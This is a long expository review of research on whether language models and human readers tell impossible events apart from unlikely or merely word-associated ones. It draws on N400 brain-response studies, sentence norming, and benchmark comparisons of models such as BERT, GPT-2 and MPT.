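# Whether language models separate what is possible from what is merely word-associated

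## How do "possible", "likely" and "associated" differ?

"The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" describes an odd but possible event, because an explorer is a person and could write a ticket. Replacing "explorer" with "brake" makes the event impossible, because a brake is an object and cannot issue a ticket. Yet "brake" is more closely associated with cars than "explorer" is. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues used this pair of sentences in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) to test language models, computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words.

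A language model can assign a probability to any sentence. That probability may be high because the sentence describes something that could happen, or because its words often occur together. Usually both are true, since most writing about parking tickets concerns people who issue them. The explorer and brake examples separate the two causes. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, first built such sentences for human readers. Two sentences that are identical except for one controlled difference form a *minimal pair*, and the word that differs is the *critical word*. Michaelov and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because models in practical use will encounter unexpected situations, and they name medicine as a field where confusing the rare with the impossible would be serious.

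### Possibility, typicality, plausibility and relatedness

An event is *possible* if it could happen in the world as it is. *Typicality* is how ordinary the event is. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) uses typicality ratings from people who answered questions such as "How common is it for an actor to win an award?" on a scale from 1 to 7. An actor winning a battle is less typical than an actor winning an award, but it is still possible.

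*Plausibility* is how reasonable an event seems to people. Kauf and colleagues asked people to rate most of their sentences, again from 1 to 7, for how "plausible, i.e., likely to occur in the real world" they were. An unusual event, such as using a banana for a snowman's nose, can still seem fairly reasonable. Some implausible events are possible, such as "The boy tutored the nanny", while others are implausible because they are impossible, such as "the laptop bought the teacher", since a laptop cannot buy anything.

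A plausibility scale does not separate those last two cases well. Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood (2018), in *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, asked eight people to rate German sentence pairs for plausibility and possibility. In one implausible but possible item, a woman with a very small room buys a pig to save space. Endings of this kind averaged 1.11 on a plausibility scale from 1 to 5, and impossible endings averaged 1.02. The difference was larger on a separate possibility scale from 1 to 4, where the averages were 2.00 and 1.20. Even so, 2.00 is a low score for possible events, so the raters evidently did not treat possibility as a yes-or-no question.

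*Semantic relatedness* is how strongly a word is associated with the topic of its context, whether or not the sentence makes sense. *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension* (Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland, 2021), the source of the parking-ticket sentences, measured it with latent semantic analysis, which scores how similar words are based on the texts in which they occur. Each critical word's relatedness is the average of its similarity scores with the content words before it. One of the paper's sentences begins "The prescription for the mental disorder was written by the" and has five endings. Each figure below is an average over all 155 sentences with the same type of ending.

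| Ending | Could it happen? | Relatedness | Plausibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| psychiatrist | yes, and typical | 0.23 | 6.7 |
| schizophrenic | yes, but atypical | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| guard | yes, but atypical | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| pill | no | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| fence | no | 0.04 | 1.0 |

Endings like "pill" are nearly five times as related to their context as endings like "guard", although only the guard could have written anything. People correctly rate endings like "guard" as more plausible, but by only 0.4 points. Association also affects these ratings, since raters found impossible endings slightly more plausible when the word fitted the topic.

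### Four modal categories and a naming problem

A *modal category* classifies a described event by whether it could happen. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, set out four of them, and Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, adopt the same scheme:

- Chilling a drink using ice is *probable*: it is possible and commonplace.
- Chilling a drink using snow is *improbable*: it is possible but not commonplace.
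- Chilling a drink using fire is *impossible*: it breaks a law of nature, though it might work in an imaginary world with different laws.
- Chilling a drink using yesterday is *inconceivable*: it breaks a basic requirement of meaning, so there is no world, however strange, in which one could check whether it happens.

"Inconceivable" means more than "even less likely than impossible". When Hu and colleagues asked people to rate the likelihood of events from 0 to 100, impossible events scored 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. But another group mostly sorted the two kinds into different categories. All four labels also assume a literal reading. Baking a cake inside a freezer counts as impossible, but Hu and colleagues grant that it could loosely describe making tiramisu.

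Some of the confusion over terms comes from *selectional restrictions*, the requirements that a verb places on its arguments. The subject of "buy", for instance, must be animate. A sentence that gives an inanimate thing a role only an animate being can fill is an *animacy violation*, as with the brake that issues a ticket or the laptop that buys a teacher. Kauf and colleagues, Michaelov and colleagues, and Vega-Mendoza and colleagues all call such events "impossible", as do some older studies of reading. *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* describes an experiment by Warren and McConnell in which a man uses a blow-dryer to dry spaghetti, which is possible but implausible, or uses a photo to blackmail the spaghetti, which they class as impossible.

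Lepori and colleagues classify the laptop sentence as "inconceivable" and reserve "impossible" for events that break laws of nature. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a hamster lifting a refrigerator violates physics, while a hamster entertaining a refrigerator violates the meaning of "entertain", which requires an animate audience. The distinction is not always clear. Hu and colleagues point out that washing your hair with a rainbow could fit either category.

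These differences in terminology affect which results one can compare. Michaelov and colleagues' comparison of "impossible" with improbable events corresponds to Lepori and colleagues' comparison of *inconceivable* with improbable events, on sentences from the same source. A reader who matched the results by label would compare two different tests. This report therefore states the kind of violation behind each result below, such as an animacy violation or a broken law of nature.

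### How a model assigns a probability to a sentence

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, a typical model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, in view of the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability turns these figures into a probability for the whole sentence:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

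The vertical bar means "given". Multiplying many small probabilities produces a tiny number, so researchers usually add their logarithms instead. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a higher surprisal means a less expected word or sentence.

Let c stand for the shared opening, "The car was given a parking ticket by the". The two sentences then have these probabilities:

P(explorer sentence) = P(c) × P(explorer | c) × P(full stop | c, explorer)

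P(brake sentence) = P(c) × P(brake | c) × P(full stop | c, brake)

The factor P(c) is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second. The comparison rests on the critical word and on whatever follows it. Here is an example with invented numbers, which come from no actual model:

| Invented example | explorer | brake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the critical word after the opening | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
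| Probability of a full stop after that word | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.00010 | 0.00018 |
| Surprisal (natural logarithm) | 9.21 | 8.62 |

This imaginary model ranks the impossible sentence above the possible one by a factor of 1.8. Suppose instead that the probability of a full stop after "brake" were 0.1, because the model gave most of the probability to continuations such as "brake inspector". The product for "brake" would fall to 0.00006, and the ranking would reverse without any change in the critical words. Michaelov and colleagues add a full stop to every sentence because, without one, an animacy violation may be only the beginning of a sensible sentence.

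Not every study's score has this simple form. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher" first differ at the second word, so almost nothing cancels, but they contain the same words, so neither benefits from a more common one. Hu and colleagues score only the ending of each phrase and average over its tokens, so that a word does not score lower just because the model splits it into more pieces. Kauf and colleagues also test models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. For these models, they hide the tokens one at a time and add up the log-probabilities. Changing the critical word then also changes the scores of the opening words, so the cancellation above does not apply.

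Most of this work uses *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. *Instruction-tuned models* are trained further to follow requests and give helpful answers, and *reasoning models* have learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kauf and colleagues exclude models with this extra training because they want to know what word prediction alone can teach. Michaelov and colleagues likewise study the knowledge that enters into prediction rather than the ability to answer questions about it. These are sound reasons, but most assistants people use are instruction-tuned or reasoning models, so a finding about a base model's probabilities may not apply to an assistant's stated answers.

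Sentence probability is also the probability of a text, not of the event the text describes. Hu and colleagues give the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from his "fire-breathing" companion. "Dragon" is an excellent guess for the next word, even though dragons don't exist. Ordinary events create the opposite problem, known as reporting bias. People seldom write down what everyone takes for granted, so text under-represents ordinary events and over-represents remarkable ones.

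### What a correct ranking leaves open

Researchers often want to know whether a language model has a *world model*, an internal representation of how things in the world behave and constrain one another that can be used for prediction and inference. Usage varies, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) states that the term lacks a precise definition. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. This model only needs to capture the aspects of the environment that help with prediction and control. Lepori and colleagues emphasise causal principles, and hold that a world model must represent why states change as they do and what cannot happen, as well as the current state.

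*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a stricter criterion for whether a network uses a world model. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation passes through a simplified state, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, that is sufficient to determine the movement. The proposal adds checks that this state is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

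Ranking two sentences correctly falls well short of any such criterion, because different processes can produce the same ranking. Nouns for people often come before "bought" and nouns for goods after it, so a program that counts these patterns can prefer "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher" without any representation of buying. Kauf and colleagues tested roughly this kind of program, which adds up how strongly a verb is associated with its subject and with its object. It ranked 66% of pairs like this one correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A more elaborate system, which combines such statistics with measures of word similarity, reached 90%. The language models in the same study did better than both, so they must pick up more than these simple counts, but we can't tell from their scores what else they pick up.

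A wrong ranking is also weak evidence. A network might represent that brakes don't write tickets and still give "brake" the higher probability, because its output has to reflect everything that makes a word likely in text, including the topic of the sentence.

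## How do experiments on people separate world knowledge from word association?

Experimenters can separate world knowledge from word association in two ways. They can hold association constant across two sentences, so that it cannot explain a difference in how people respond to them. Or they can vary association and possibility independently and measure the effect of each.

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) held word association constant. In one of their scenarios, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Clothes are the ordinary choice. Leaves are unusual but would work, while water would leak out. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the workable and unworkable words were equally related to their contexts, but readers rated leaves as significantly more sensible than water.

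The experiment challenged theories that derive a word's meaning from the texts in which it occurs. One was latent semantic analysis (LSA), the measure of relatedness described above, which reduces each word to about 300 numbers. Its inventors had suggested that people could infer most word meanings from experience with words alone. Glenberg and Robertson replied that such a system must fail on new situations because past texts don't describe them. People, by contrast, had no trouble seeing that a newspaper can protect one's face from the wind and a matchbook cannot.

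In their own explanation, a reader first connects each phrase to an object or a mental image of one, then works out the object's *affordances*, the actions it allows a particular kind of body to perform, and finally combines these actions according to the sentence's grammar. "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb" makes sense if Jareb is a person but not if he is a pet fish. The ratings support the claim that readers know something LSA does not capture. They are weaker evidence for the three steps, because any process that uses knowledge of water and wool could produce the same ratings. "Sensible" is also a looser standard than "possible", since one can pour water into a sweater even though the result won't serve as a pillow.

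### Crossing possibility with relatedness

Holding association constant has a cost, as Michaelov and colleagues point out. It removes the cases in which association favours the wrong answer, and those are the cases that would expose a reader, or a program, that relied on it. Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012), in *Multiple influences of semantic memory on sentence processing*, therefore varied both properties. One of their sentences begins "The pianist played his music while the bass was strummed by the". Its ordinary ending is "guitarist", and the four odd endings form a grid:

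| | Related to the context | Unrelated to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Possible but atypical | drummer | gravedigger |
| Impossible (animacy violation) | drum | coffin |

Researchers call this a *crossed design* because each level of one property occurs with each level of the other. Comparing "drummer" with "drum" shows the effect of possibility while relatedness stays about the same. Comparing "drummer" with "gravedigger" shows the effect of relatedness among possible events, and comparing "drum" with "coffin" shows it among impossible ones. If relatedness matters more for possible events than for impossible ones, or the reverse, the two properties *interact*. The cues conflict when "gravedigger" is compared with "drum", because the word that makes the event possible is the less related one.

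To obtain unrelated endings, Paczynski and Kuperberg paired scenarios on different topics and swapped their nouns. For example, "coffin" is related to its own scenario but not to the one about the bass. The same inanimate nouns therefore appear in both columns, so their length and frequency cannot explain a difference between the columns. The rows are harder to match because they use different words, such as "drummer" and "drum". The inanimate nouns were more frequent than the animate ones and about one letter shorter. Frequent words are generally easier to process, so the difference in frequency could hide some of the difficulty that an impossible word causes. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues revised and extended these materials, and made the average frequencies of the four odd endings nearly equal.

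Mandarin allows a version of the design in which the verb is the critical word, because both nouns can come before it. Michaelov and colleagues reproduce sentences of this kind from Chow and Phillips (2013), in which a student "solved", "hung", "baffled" or "restrained" a maths problem. Hanging the problem is odd but possible, and the verb is unrelated to the topic. Baffling it is impossible, because only something with a mind can be baffled, but the verb is closely related to students and maths problems. A maths problem can baffle a student, so a reader who noticed only which words occurred, and not who did what to whom, would find nothing wrong with the sentence. The set has no verb that is related, possible and atypical, so it cannot provide all the comparisons in the grid.

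### How researchers check their materials

Before an experiment, researchers usually test the sentences on separate groups of people to confirm that each sentence has the intended properties. This is called *norming*. In a *cloze test*, people read a text up to the critical word and supply the word they think comes next. A word's *cloze probability* is the share of people who give it. Metusalem, Kutas and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Language Comprehension*, used thirty students to norm 72 short scenarios. In one scenario, a blizzard has closed the schools and the children spend the day outside building a big ____. The most common answer was "snowman". Across the scenarios, the most common answer had an average cloze probability of 0.81.

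Cloze tests cannot rank words that nobody supplies. With thirty respondents, a possible but unusual word and an impossible one can both score zero. Plausibility ratings cover more of the range, but they too place the unlikely and the impossible close together at the bottom of the scale, as the previous section showed.

Researchers commonly measure relatedness with LSA because it ignores word order. Paczynski and Kuperberg note that it treats "the chef cooked the pasta" and "the pasta cooked the chef" as equally related to kitchens. This is useful in a measure of association, which should not depend on who did what to whom, though it is a serious defect in a theory of meaning. LSA also merges the senses of a word, so "bass" the fish and "bass" the instrument share one set of numbers. Paczynski and Kuperberg argue that this matters little when averaging over several hundred sentences.

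Before the sentence ends, a reader could take "strummed by the drum" to mean that someone strummed the bass next to the drum. To check whether people read it that way, Paczynski and Kuperberg showed students the sentences only up to the critical noun, followed by three dots, and asked them to rate how likely the event was from 1 to 7. Endings like "drum" averaged 1.8, endings like "coffin" 1.3, and endings like "guitarist" 6.3, so few people can have read "by" as "next to".

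Vega-Mendoza and colleagues were stricter. They wrote sentences that no later words could make sensible, with odd nouns that would not work figuratively and could not easily begin a sensible compound noun. Such screening depends on what the writers can imagine, and they missed "brake inspector". Figurative readings, like the tiramisu "baked" in a freezer, are just as hard to rule out completely.

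### The N400 and what it reflects

Most of the studies below measure electrical activity at the scalp while people read a sentence one word at a time. Averaging over many trials reveals a small, regular response to each word. The *N400* is a negative wave in this response that begins about 250 milliseconds after the word appears and peaks at around 400. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it in 1980 using sentences in which someone spreads warm bread with butter or with socks. Most words produce an N400, as *Category Mistakes Electrified* explains, but "socks" produces a larger one than "butter". Printing a word in a larger font typically does not increase its N400.

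Researchers disagree about what the N400 reflects. *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials dissociate general reading experience* (2026) lists three accounts: the effort of fitting a word into the meaning of the sentence, the effort of retrieving the word's meaning from memory, and the gap between the meaning a reader predicted and the one that arrived. Which account is right affects how to interpret a reduced N400 to an impossible word. If the N400 reflects fitting, the reader fitted the word into the sentence more easily than they should have. On the retrieval account, which *A time and place for language comprehension* sets out, the topic only made the word's meaning easier to retrieve, and the reader may never have accepted the event. Kuperberg (2016) notes that the size of the N400 often follows plausibility or cloze probability, with important exceptions to both patterns.

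*Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes an early exception, an experiment by Fischler and colleagues (1983) in which participants judged whether simple statements were true. The size of the N400 depended on whether the two nouns were related and was unaffected by "not". "A bee is a truck" produced a larger N400 than "A bee is an insect", and "A bee is not a truck" produced a larger N400 than "A bee is not an insect", even though the truck sentence is true and the insect sentence is false when negated.

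These sentences are odd because people rarely need to deny that a bee is a truck. Paczynski and Kuperberg cite later work by Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) in which the negation had a natural purpose. In that study, the N400 was smaller when a statement fitted world knowledge than when its negation contradicted it, even though the content words were the same. They also cite an experiment on short stories in which the critical word was equally related to the preceding text in each condition. The N400 was still smaller when the events were causally connected. Association therefore cannot explain all of the early response.

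Hagoort, Hald and colleagues (2004), in *Integration of Word Meaning and World Knowledge in Language Comprehension*, compared a factual error with an error of meaning. Dutch trains are yellow, so calling them white is false, though trains could be white. Calling them sour applies a word for taste to something that has none. Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow", with "sour" producing the largest, and readers registered both errors equally quickly. They conclude that readers draw on word meaning and world knowledge rapidly and in parallel.

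Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014) dispute the timing in *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*. They used sentences in which even the correct word was hard to predict, and found that errors of meaning differed from correct sentences in the P2, a wave that comes before the N400. The train sentences also do not control for word association, because someone who knows that Dutch trains are yellow has probably encountered "trains" and "yellow" together many times.

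A story can reverse the usual pattern. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) gave readers a cartoon-like story about an amorous peanut. According to Van Berkum (2008), the last word of "the peanut is in love" then produced a smaller N400 than the last word of "the peanut is salted", although salted peanuts are far more typical and a peanut in love violates animacy. Readers thus quickly stop applying a selectional restriction when the context describes a world in which it does not hold. Association between "in love" and the story's romantic theme could explain part of the effect, but Van Berkum cites other experiments as evidence that word-to-word priming cannot explain such context effects in general.

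### When an impossible word fits the topic

Metusalem and colleagues tested the effect of topic directly. After the blizzard story, the children were building a big "snowman", "jacket" or "towel". Nobody had offered "jacket" or "towel" in the cloze test, and neither makes sense there, but jackets do belong to a snowy day. To find related words like "jacket", the researchers asked another 45 students to picture each event and list people or things likely to be present but not mentioned. They then used these words as the unrelated words in other scenarios, matching each pair for animacy and concreteness.

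Thirty participants read the scenarios and answered simple comprehension questions. The expected words produced the smallest N400 and the unrelated words the largest, with the related but senseless words in between. Metusalem and colleagues favour the explanation that a reader activates knowledge of the whole event, including parts that do not fit the grammar at that point in the sentence.

A simpler explanation is that "snowman" had come to mind and primed "jacket". Metusalem and colleagues checked this against norms in which people name the first word that another word brings to mind. People gave the related words in response to the expected ones about once in two thousand cases, and the unrelated words once in ten thousand, so direct priming of this kind is unlikely. But the related words were still closer to their contexts in LSA, with an average similarity of 0.268, against 0.220 for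 the unrelated words. They reply that language about events will naturally mirror the structure of those events. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment cannot separate knowledge of events from knowledge of which words occur together.

The journal version, *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Sentence Comprehension* (Metusalem and colleagues, 2012), added a control. According to *Activating words beyond the unfolding sentence* (Hintz, Meyer and Huettig, 2020), participants read the last sentence without the two that introduced the event, and the related word lost its advantage. The advantage must therefore have come from the introduction, but it remains open whether the event described there or the individual words produced it. Researchers later gave language models one of the journal version's items, in which a visitor to an art museum waits in a long "line", "painting"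 or "toothbrush".

Both odd words in these scenarios make no sense, so the design cannot show whether association helps an impossible word as much as it helps an unlikely one. The crossed design can, but the two main experiments that used it gave conflicting results.

Paczynski and Kuperberg had twenty people read sentences and press a button to indicate whether each one made sense. Filler sentences ensured that inanimate nouns appeared equally often in plausible and implausible sentences, so an inanimate noun did not give away the answer. Association had a strong effect among possible events. "Drummer" produced an N400 hardly different from that of "guitarist", while "gravedigger" produced a much larger one, even though people rated endings like "drummer" only 2.4 for plausibility, compared with 6.3 for endings like "guitarist". Association had no detectable effect among impossible events,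 where "drum" was no easier to process than "coffin". They concluded that the brain gives priority to animacy, and that association helps only words that meet the verb's basic requirement.

Vega-Mendoza and colleagues found a problem with this conclusion in the original data. If readers checked animacy first, "coffin" should have produced a larger N400 than "gravedigger", but the published graphs show almost no difference between such endings. They also questioned the procedure, because each participant had seen every scenario twice, with different endings. In their own experiment, each participant saw each scenario only once, and they analysed data from forty people. The table gives the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the critical word, and a lower figure means a larger N400. It also gives the share of sentences that participants called implausible and how long they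 took to answer correctly after a question mark appeared.

| Ending of "The prescription … was written by the" | Voltage (microvolts) | Called implausible | Response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| psychiatrist (typical) | 3.62 | 8% | 459 |
| schizophrenic (possible, related) | 2.35 | 83% | 497 |
| guard (possible, unrelated) | 1.17 | 91% | 442 |
| pill (impossible, related) | 0.18 | 93% | 394 |
| fence (impossible, unrelated) | −0.55 | 99% | 350 |

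The N400 was on average 1.95 microvolts smaller for possible words than for impossible ones, and 0.96 microvolts smaller for related words than for unrelated ones. Association did not appear to help only the possible words. A statistical comparison favoured the account with no interaction between possibility and association by a factor of 4.5, substantial but not overwhelming evidence. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues take this to mean that readers use animacy and knowledge of events at the same time.

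The claim that association makes even impossible words easier to process depends on pooling the data. On its own, the difference between endings like "pill" and endings like "fence" was 0.73 microvolts and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). When Vega-Mendoza and colleagues repeated the experiment without the plausibility question, they still found an effect of animacy but no longer found one of association. With only seventeen usable participants, that version may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The museum and blizzard scenarios provide some independent support, because association made senseless words easier to process there without any plausibility question, and about a third of the related words in the journal version also violated animacy.

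Association can have an effect without outweighing possibility. In the forty-person experiment, the possible ending "guard" produced a smaller N400 on average than the impossible ending "pill", even though association favored "pill". Paczynski and Kuperberg, however, found no effect of association among impossible words. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues read the graphs from that study as also showing no effect of animacy among unrelated words, which would put "gravedigger" and "drum" roughly level. Neither paper directly tested this kind of pair, in which possibility and association conflict, although it is the most useful one for a comparison with language models.

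Paczynski and Kuperberg also recorded a positive wave, known as the *P600*, between 700 and 900 milliseconds after an impossible word, whether or not the word fitted the topic. They suggested that the wave occurs when a reader detects an event that cannot happen. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues did not find this pattern. In their data, the late wave was largest for the sentences that people found hardest to judge, such as the one about the schizophrenic, and the differences between sentences disappeared when people did not have to judge them. They attributed the wave to making the decision.

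### What people decide when they have time

Association has much less influence by the end of a sentence. Participants rejected 93% of the sentences with endings like "pill", so a fitting topic seldom led them to accept an impossible event. Association still had some effect, since they rejected 99% of the sentences with endings like "fence", and did so faster.

However, these answers do not separate the possible from the impossible, because people were asked about plausibility. They called "guard" endings implausible about as often as "pill" endings, and they were right to, given the question. The distinction is clearer when people are asked about possibility, as Quante and colleagues showed with their two scales.

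Asking people to choose between named categories works even better. Hu and colleagues gave 149 American adults 70 short descriptions, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and asked them to label each as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. Participants were highly consistent in choosing the intended labels, which guessing would match 25% of the time. Because they had first studied definitions and examples of the four categories, the result shows that adults can draw these distinctions when someone explains them, but not that they do so unprompted while reading.

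Comparisons between models and people therefore depend on which human measure is used. The N400, like the probability of a word, reflects a mix of possibility, association and expectation. Considered answers to direct questions about possibility depend far less on association, at least in adults.

Young children find the same question hard. Shtulman and Carey (2007) and several later studies, which Hu and colleagues summarise, asked children about impossible events, such as walking on water, and merely improbable ones, such as growing a beard down to one's toes. Even preschoolers distinguish impossible events from ordinary ones, but they tend to call improbable events impossible too, and they learn to tell the two apart only gradually. They treat unfamiliar events as impossible, which is a mistake about typicality rather than association. However, a small child who calls something impossible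 might mean only that nobody does it.

One explanation, which Hu and colleagues attribute to Harris (2021), is that children try to imagine the event, fail, and take the failure as evidence that it cannot occur. Adults can easily imagine a feather levitating by the power of thought and still say it is impossible, so they must use some further test.

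## Do models rate impossible events below unlikely ones?

Researchers began testing language models on psycholinguists' sentences soon after Google released BERT in 2018. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) chose sentences on which the N400 and people's considered answers disagree, to test whether BERT is insensitive to the same information as the N400. In one item, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing that ____, which people complete with "lipstick". The larger of two versions of BERT ranked the expected word first in 35% of 34 such items. It still did so in 17% when Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, so the words alone, without their order, may have been enough for about half of its successes.

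BERT generally gave a word such as "served" a higher probability after "which customer the waitress had" than after "which waitress the customer had", though the difference was smaller than in people's answers. Adding "not" to "A robin is a ____" hardly changed its preference for "bird", much as "not" had no effect on the N400 in Fischler and colleagues' experiment. But these materials don't compare impossible events with unlikely ones, since a customer serving a waitress is rare but possible.

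### Swapping who did what to whom

Kauf and colleagues included impossible events in their tests, which used 1,215 sentence pairs from three sets that earlier researchers had written for studies of people. The first four rows of this table come from the largest set.

| Type of pair | Number | Example | The odd version is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and an object swap roles | 128 | The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | mostly impossible (animacy violation) |
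| Two people or animals swap roles | 129 | The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | unlikely |
| Control pairs | 134 | The cheerleader kissed the quarterback / The quarterback kissed the cheerleader | as plausible as the other |
| Passive versions of all the above | 391 | The laptop was bought by the teacher / The teacher was bought by the laptop | as above |
| A different object | 395 | The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | atypical |
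| Two people swap roles, present tense | 38 | The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | unlikely |

Only the first row and its passive versions include impossible events, so the study's best-known result is based on 256 pairs, about a fifth of the total.

Swapping the roles in a sentence keeps the words the same, so word frequency and relatedness as measured by LSA can't explain a model's preference for one version, which must depend on word order.

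Using the order need not involve much knowledge of events, however. Leaving out "the" and the full stop, a model that reads from left to right scores the two sentences like this:

P(teacher | The) × P(bought | The teacher) × P(laptop | The teacher bought the)

P(laptop | The) × P(bought | The laptop) × P(teacher | The laptop bought the)

Models might rate the possible sentence higher just because of its opening words, if sentences begin with "The teacher" more often than with "The laptop". The passive versions test this explanation, because there the possible sentence begins with "The laptop". The models did about as well on the passives, so a tendency to put people first cannot explain their success. A slightly more abstract pattern still could, because nouns for people usually name the one who acts, whether they come before an active verb or after "by". A model that had learned only this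 pattern would rank both the active and the passive pairs correctly.

### How often the models preferred the ordinary event

Kauf and colleagues tested five base models. BERT and RoBERTa predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it, while GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT predict each word from only the words before it. MPT, the newest, dates from 2023 and has 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

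For comparison, they ran four simpler programs. One is the verb-association program, and another is the more elaborate Structured Distributional Model, which also uses word similarity. The third, TinyLSTM, is a small network that learned to predict words from a million words of text. The fourth, the "thematic fit" program, takes the nouns most strongly associated in text with the sentence's subject and verb, averages their numerical representations, and checks how similar the sentence's object is to that average.

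The table shows how often each one gave the plausible sentence the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Ordinary event against impossible event | Ordinary event against unlikely event |
|---|---|---|
| People's average ratings | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| Structured Distributional Model | 90% | no better than guessing |
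| TinyLSTM | 80% | no better than guessing |
| Thematic fit | 73% | 62% |
| Verb associations | 66% | no better than guessing |

MPT and RoBERTa were statistically indistinguishable from people on the impossible events. All five models did clearly worse than people on the unlikely ones, though still well above chance.

The human score of 100% is partly due to the method. Kauf and colleagues kept only participants who rated the ordinary person-and-object sentences at least one point higher than the swapped ones. This and other checks reduced 966 participants to 658. They also averaged the roughly 23 ratings each sentence received, which smooths out individual mistakes. This is a reasonable way to establish which sentence is more plausible, but it does not measure how often a single person would get a pair wrong.

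No pair in the study compares an impossible event with an unlikely one, although the paper's subtitle refers to "the gap between the impossible and the unlikely". Both columns compare an odd event with an ordinary one, so the figures show how well models separate each kind of odd event from ordinary events. They don't show that a model would rank "The laptop bought the teacher" below "The boy tutored the nanny". Comparing the raw scores of those two sentences wouldn't show this either, because they contain different words. Kauf and colleagues found that the scores of plausible and implausible sentences overlap heavily, and many implausible sentences score well simply because their words are common.

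The first column is also easier because its pairs contrast the two ends of Hu and colleagues' four-category scale, on which a laptop that buys a teacher is inconceivable. A model could get nearly all of these pairs right and still confuse the categories in between.

### Synonyms, human ratings and errors

More than half of the items in the largest set have a counterpart with nearly the same meaning, such as "The instructor purchased the computer" for "The teacher bought the laptop". If a model's score reflected only the event, the two wordings would score about the same. The models' scores were less consistent across such wordings than people's ratings, although the models' scores for active and passive versions agreed closely. One would expect this from a measure of how probable a text is, because "purchased" is a rarer word than "bought". A single score, without a matched sentence to compare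 it with, is therefore weak evidence of whether an event is plausible.

The models' scores also matched people's ratings better for the person-and-object sentences, with an average correlation of 0.59, than for those with two people or animals, where the average was 0.17. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Kauf and colleagues did not expect full agreement, since the models learned to predict words, not to judge plausibility.

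The unlikely events were harder for people too. On a 0-to-1 scale, people's ratings of the ordinary and odd versions differed by an average of 0.78 in the person-and-object pairs and 0.38 in the unlikely-event pairs. Models also made more errors on pairs whose two versions people rated more alike. Some of the drop between the two columns therefore comes from these smaller differences rather than any special difficulty with unlikely events.

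Closer contrasts don't explain all of the models' errors. Kauf and colleagues list fourteen pairs that at most one of four models ranked correctly. In three of them, people's ratings also went against the intended answer. For instance, people found a dentist assisting an orderly slightly more plausible than an orderly assisting a dentist. People's ratings didn't go against the intended answer in the other pairs. Yet all four models preferred "The trainee taught the craftsman" to "The craftsman taught the trainee", and a tour guide chasing a lion to a lion chasing a tour guide.

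Only one of the fourteen pairs involves a person and an object: "The milliner adorned the fedora" and "The fedora adorned the milliner". A milliner makes hats, and a hat can adorn its wearer, so the second sentence, supposedly impossible, is possible. At most two of the four models failed on any one of the real animacy violations in this set.

### Is the gap inherent to language models?

Kauf and colleagues give two reasons why impossible events might be easier for models than unlikely ones. First, their impossible sentences break a selectional restriction, and text is a good source for learning such restrictions because writers hardly ever describe laptops buying things. Second, reporting bias may lead a model to expect unlikely events too often.

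Kauf and colleagues conclude that neither animacy nor word frequency fully explains the gap. The award-and-battle pairs help test the role of animacy, because every sentence in them has a person acting on an object. Performance dropped on these pairs too.

In an early abstract of their paper, Kauf and colleagues speculated that the gap is inherent to language models. The abstracts of the final preprint and the journal version, published in *Cognitive Science* in 2023, drop this claim and report only that the gap exists. In the discussion, they still make a milder claim, predicting that robust knowledge of events will not come "for free" from learning to predict words.

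Kauf and colleagues argue that a good language model must be able to describe unlikely or impossible events, because people use language to invent stories, consider what might have happened and describe dreams. This is a good reason for a model to give such events some probability. It is a weaker reason to rank them above ordinary events when the context doesn't involve them, and Kauf and colleagues agree that without context a model should usually favour the plausible sentence.

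The study's own results on model size also count against the stronger claim. Among seven left-to-right models, even the smallest did well on the impossible events, while accuracy on the unlikely ones rose steadily with size. The gap shrinks as models grow, so it doesn't look inherent. It might still never close, because reporting bias affects the text that every model learns from. But the largest model had 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the study deliberately left out models with further training. It therefore cannot show where the improvement stops or whether today's assistants have the same gap.

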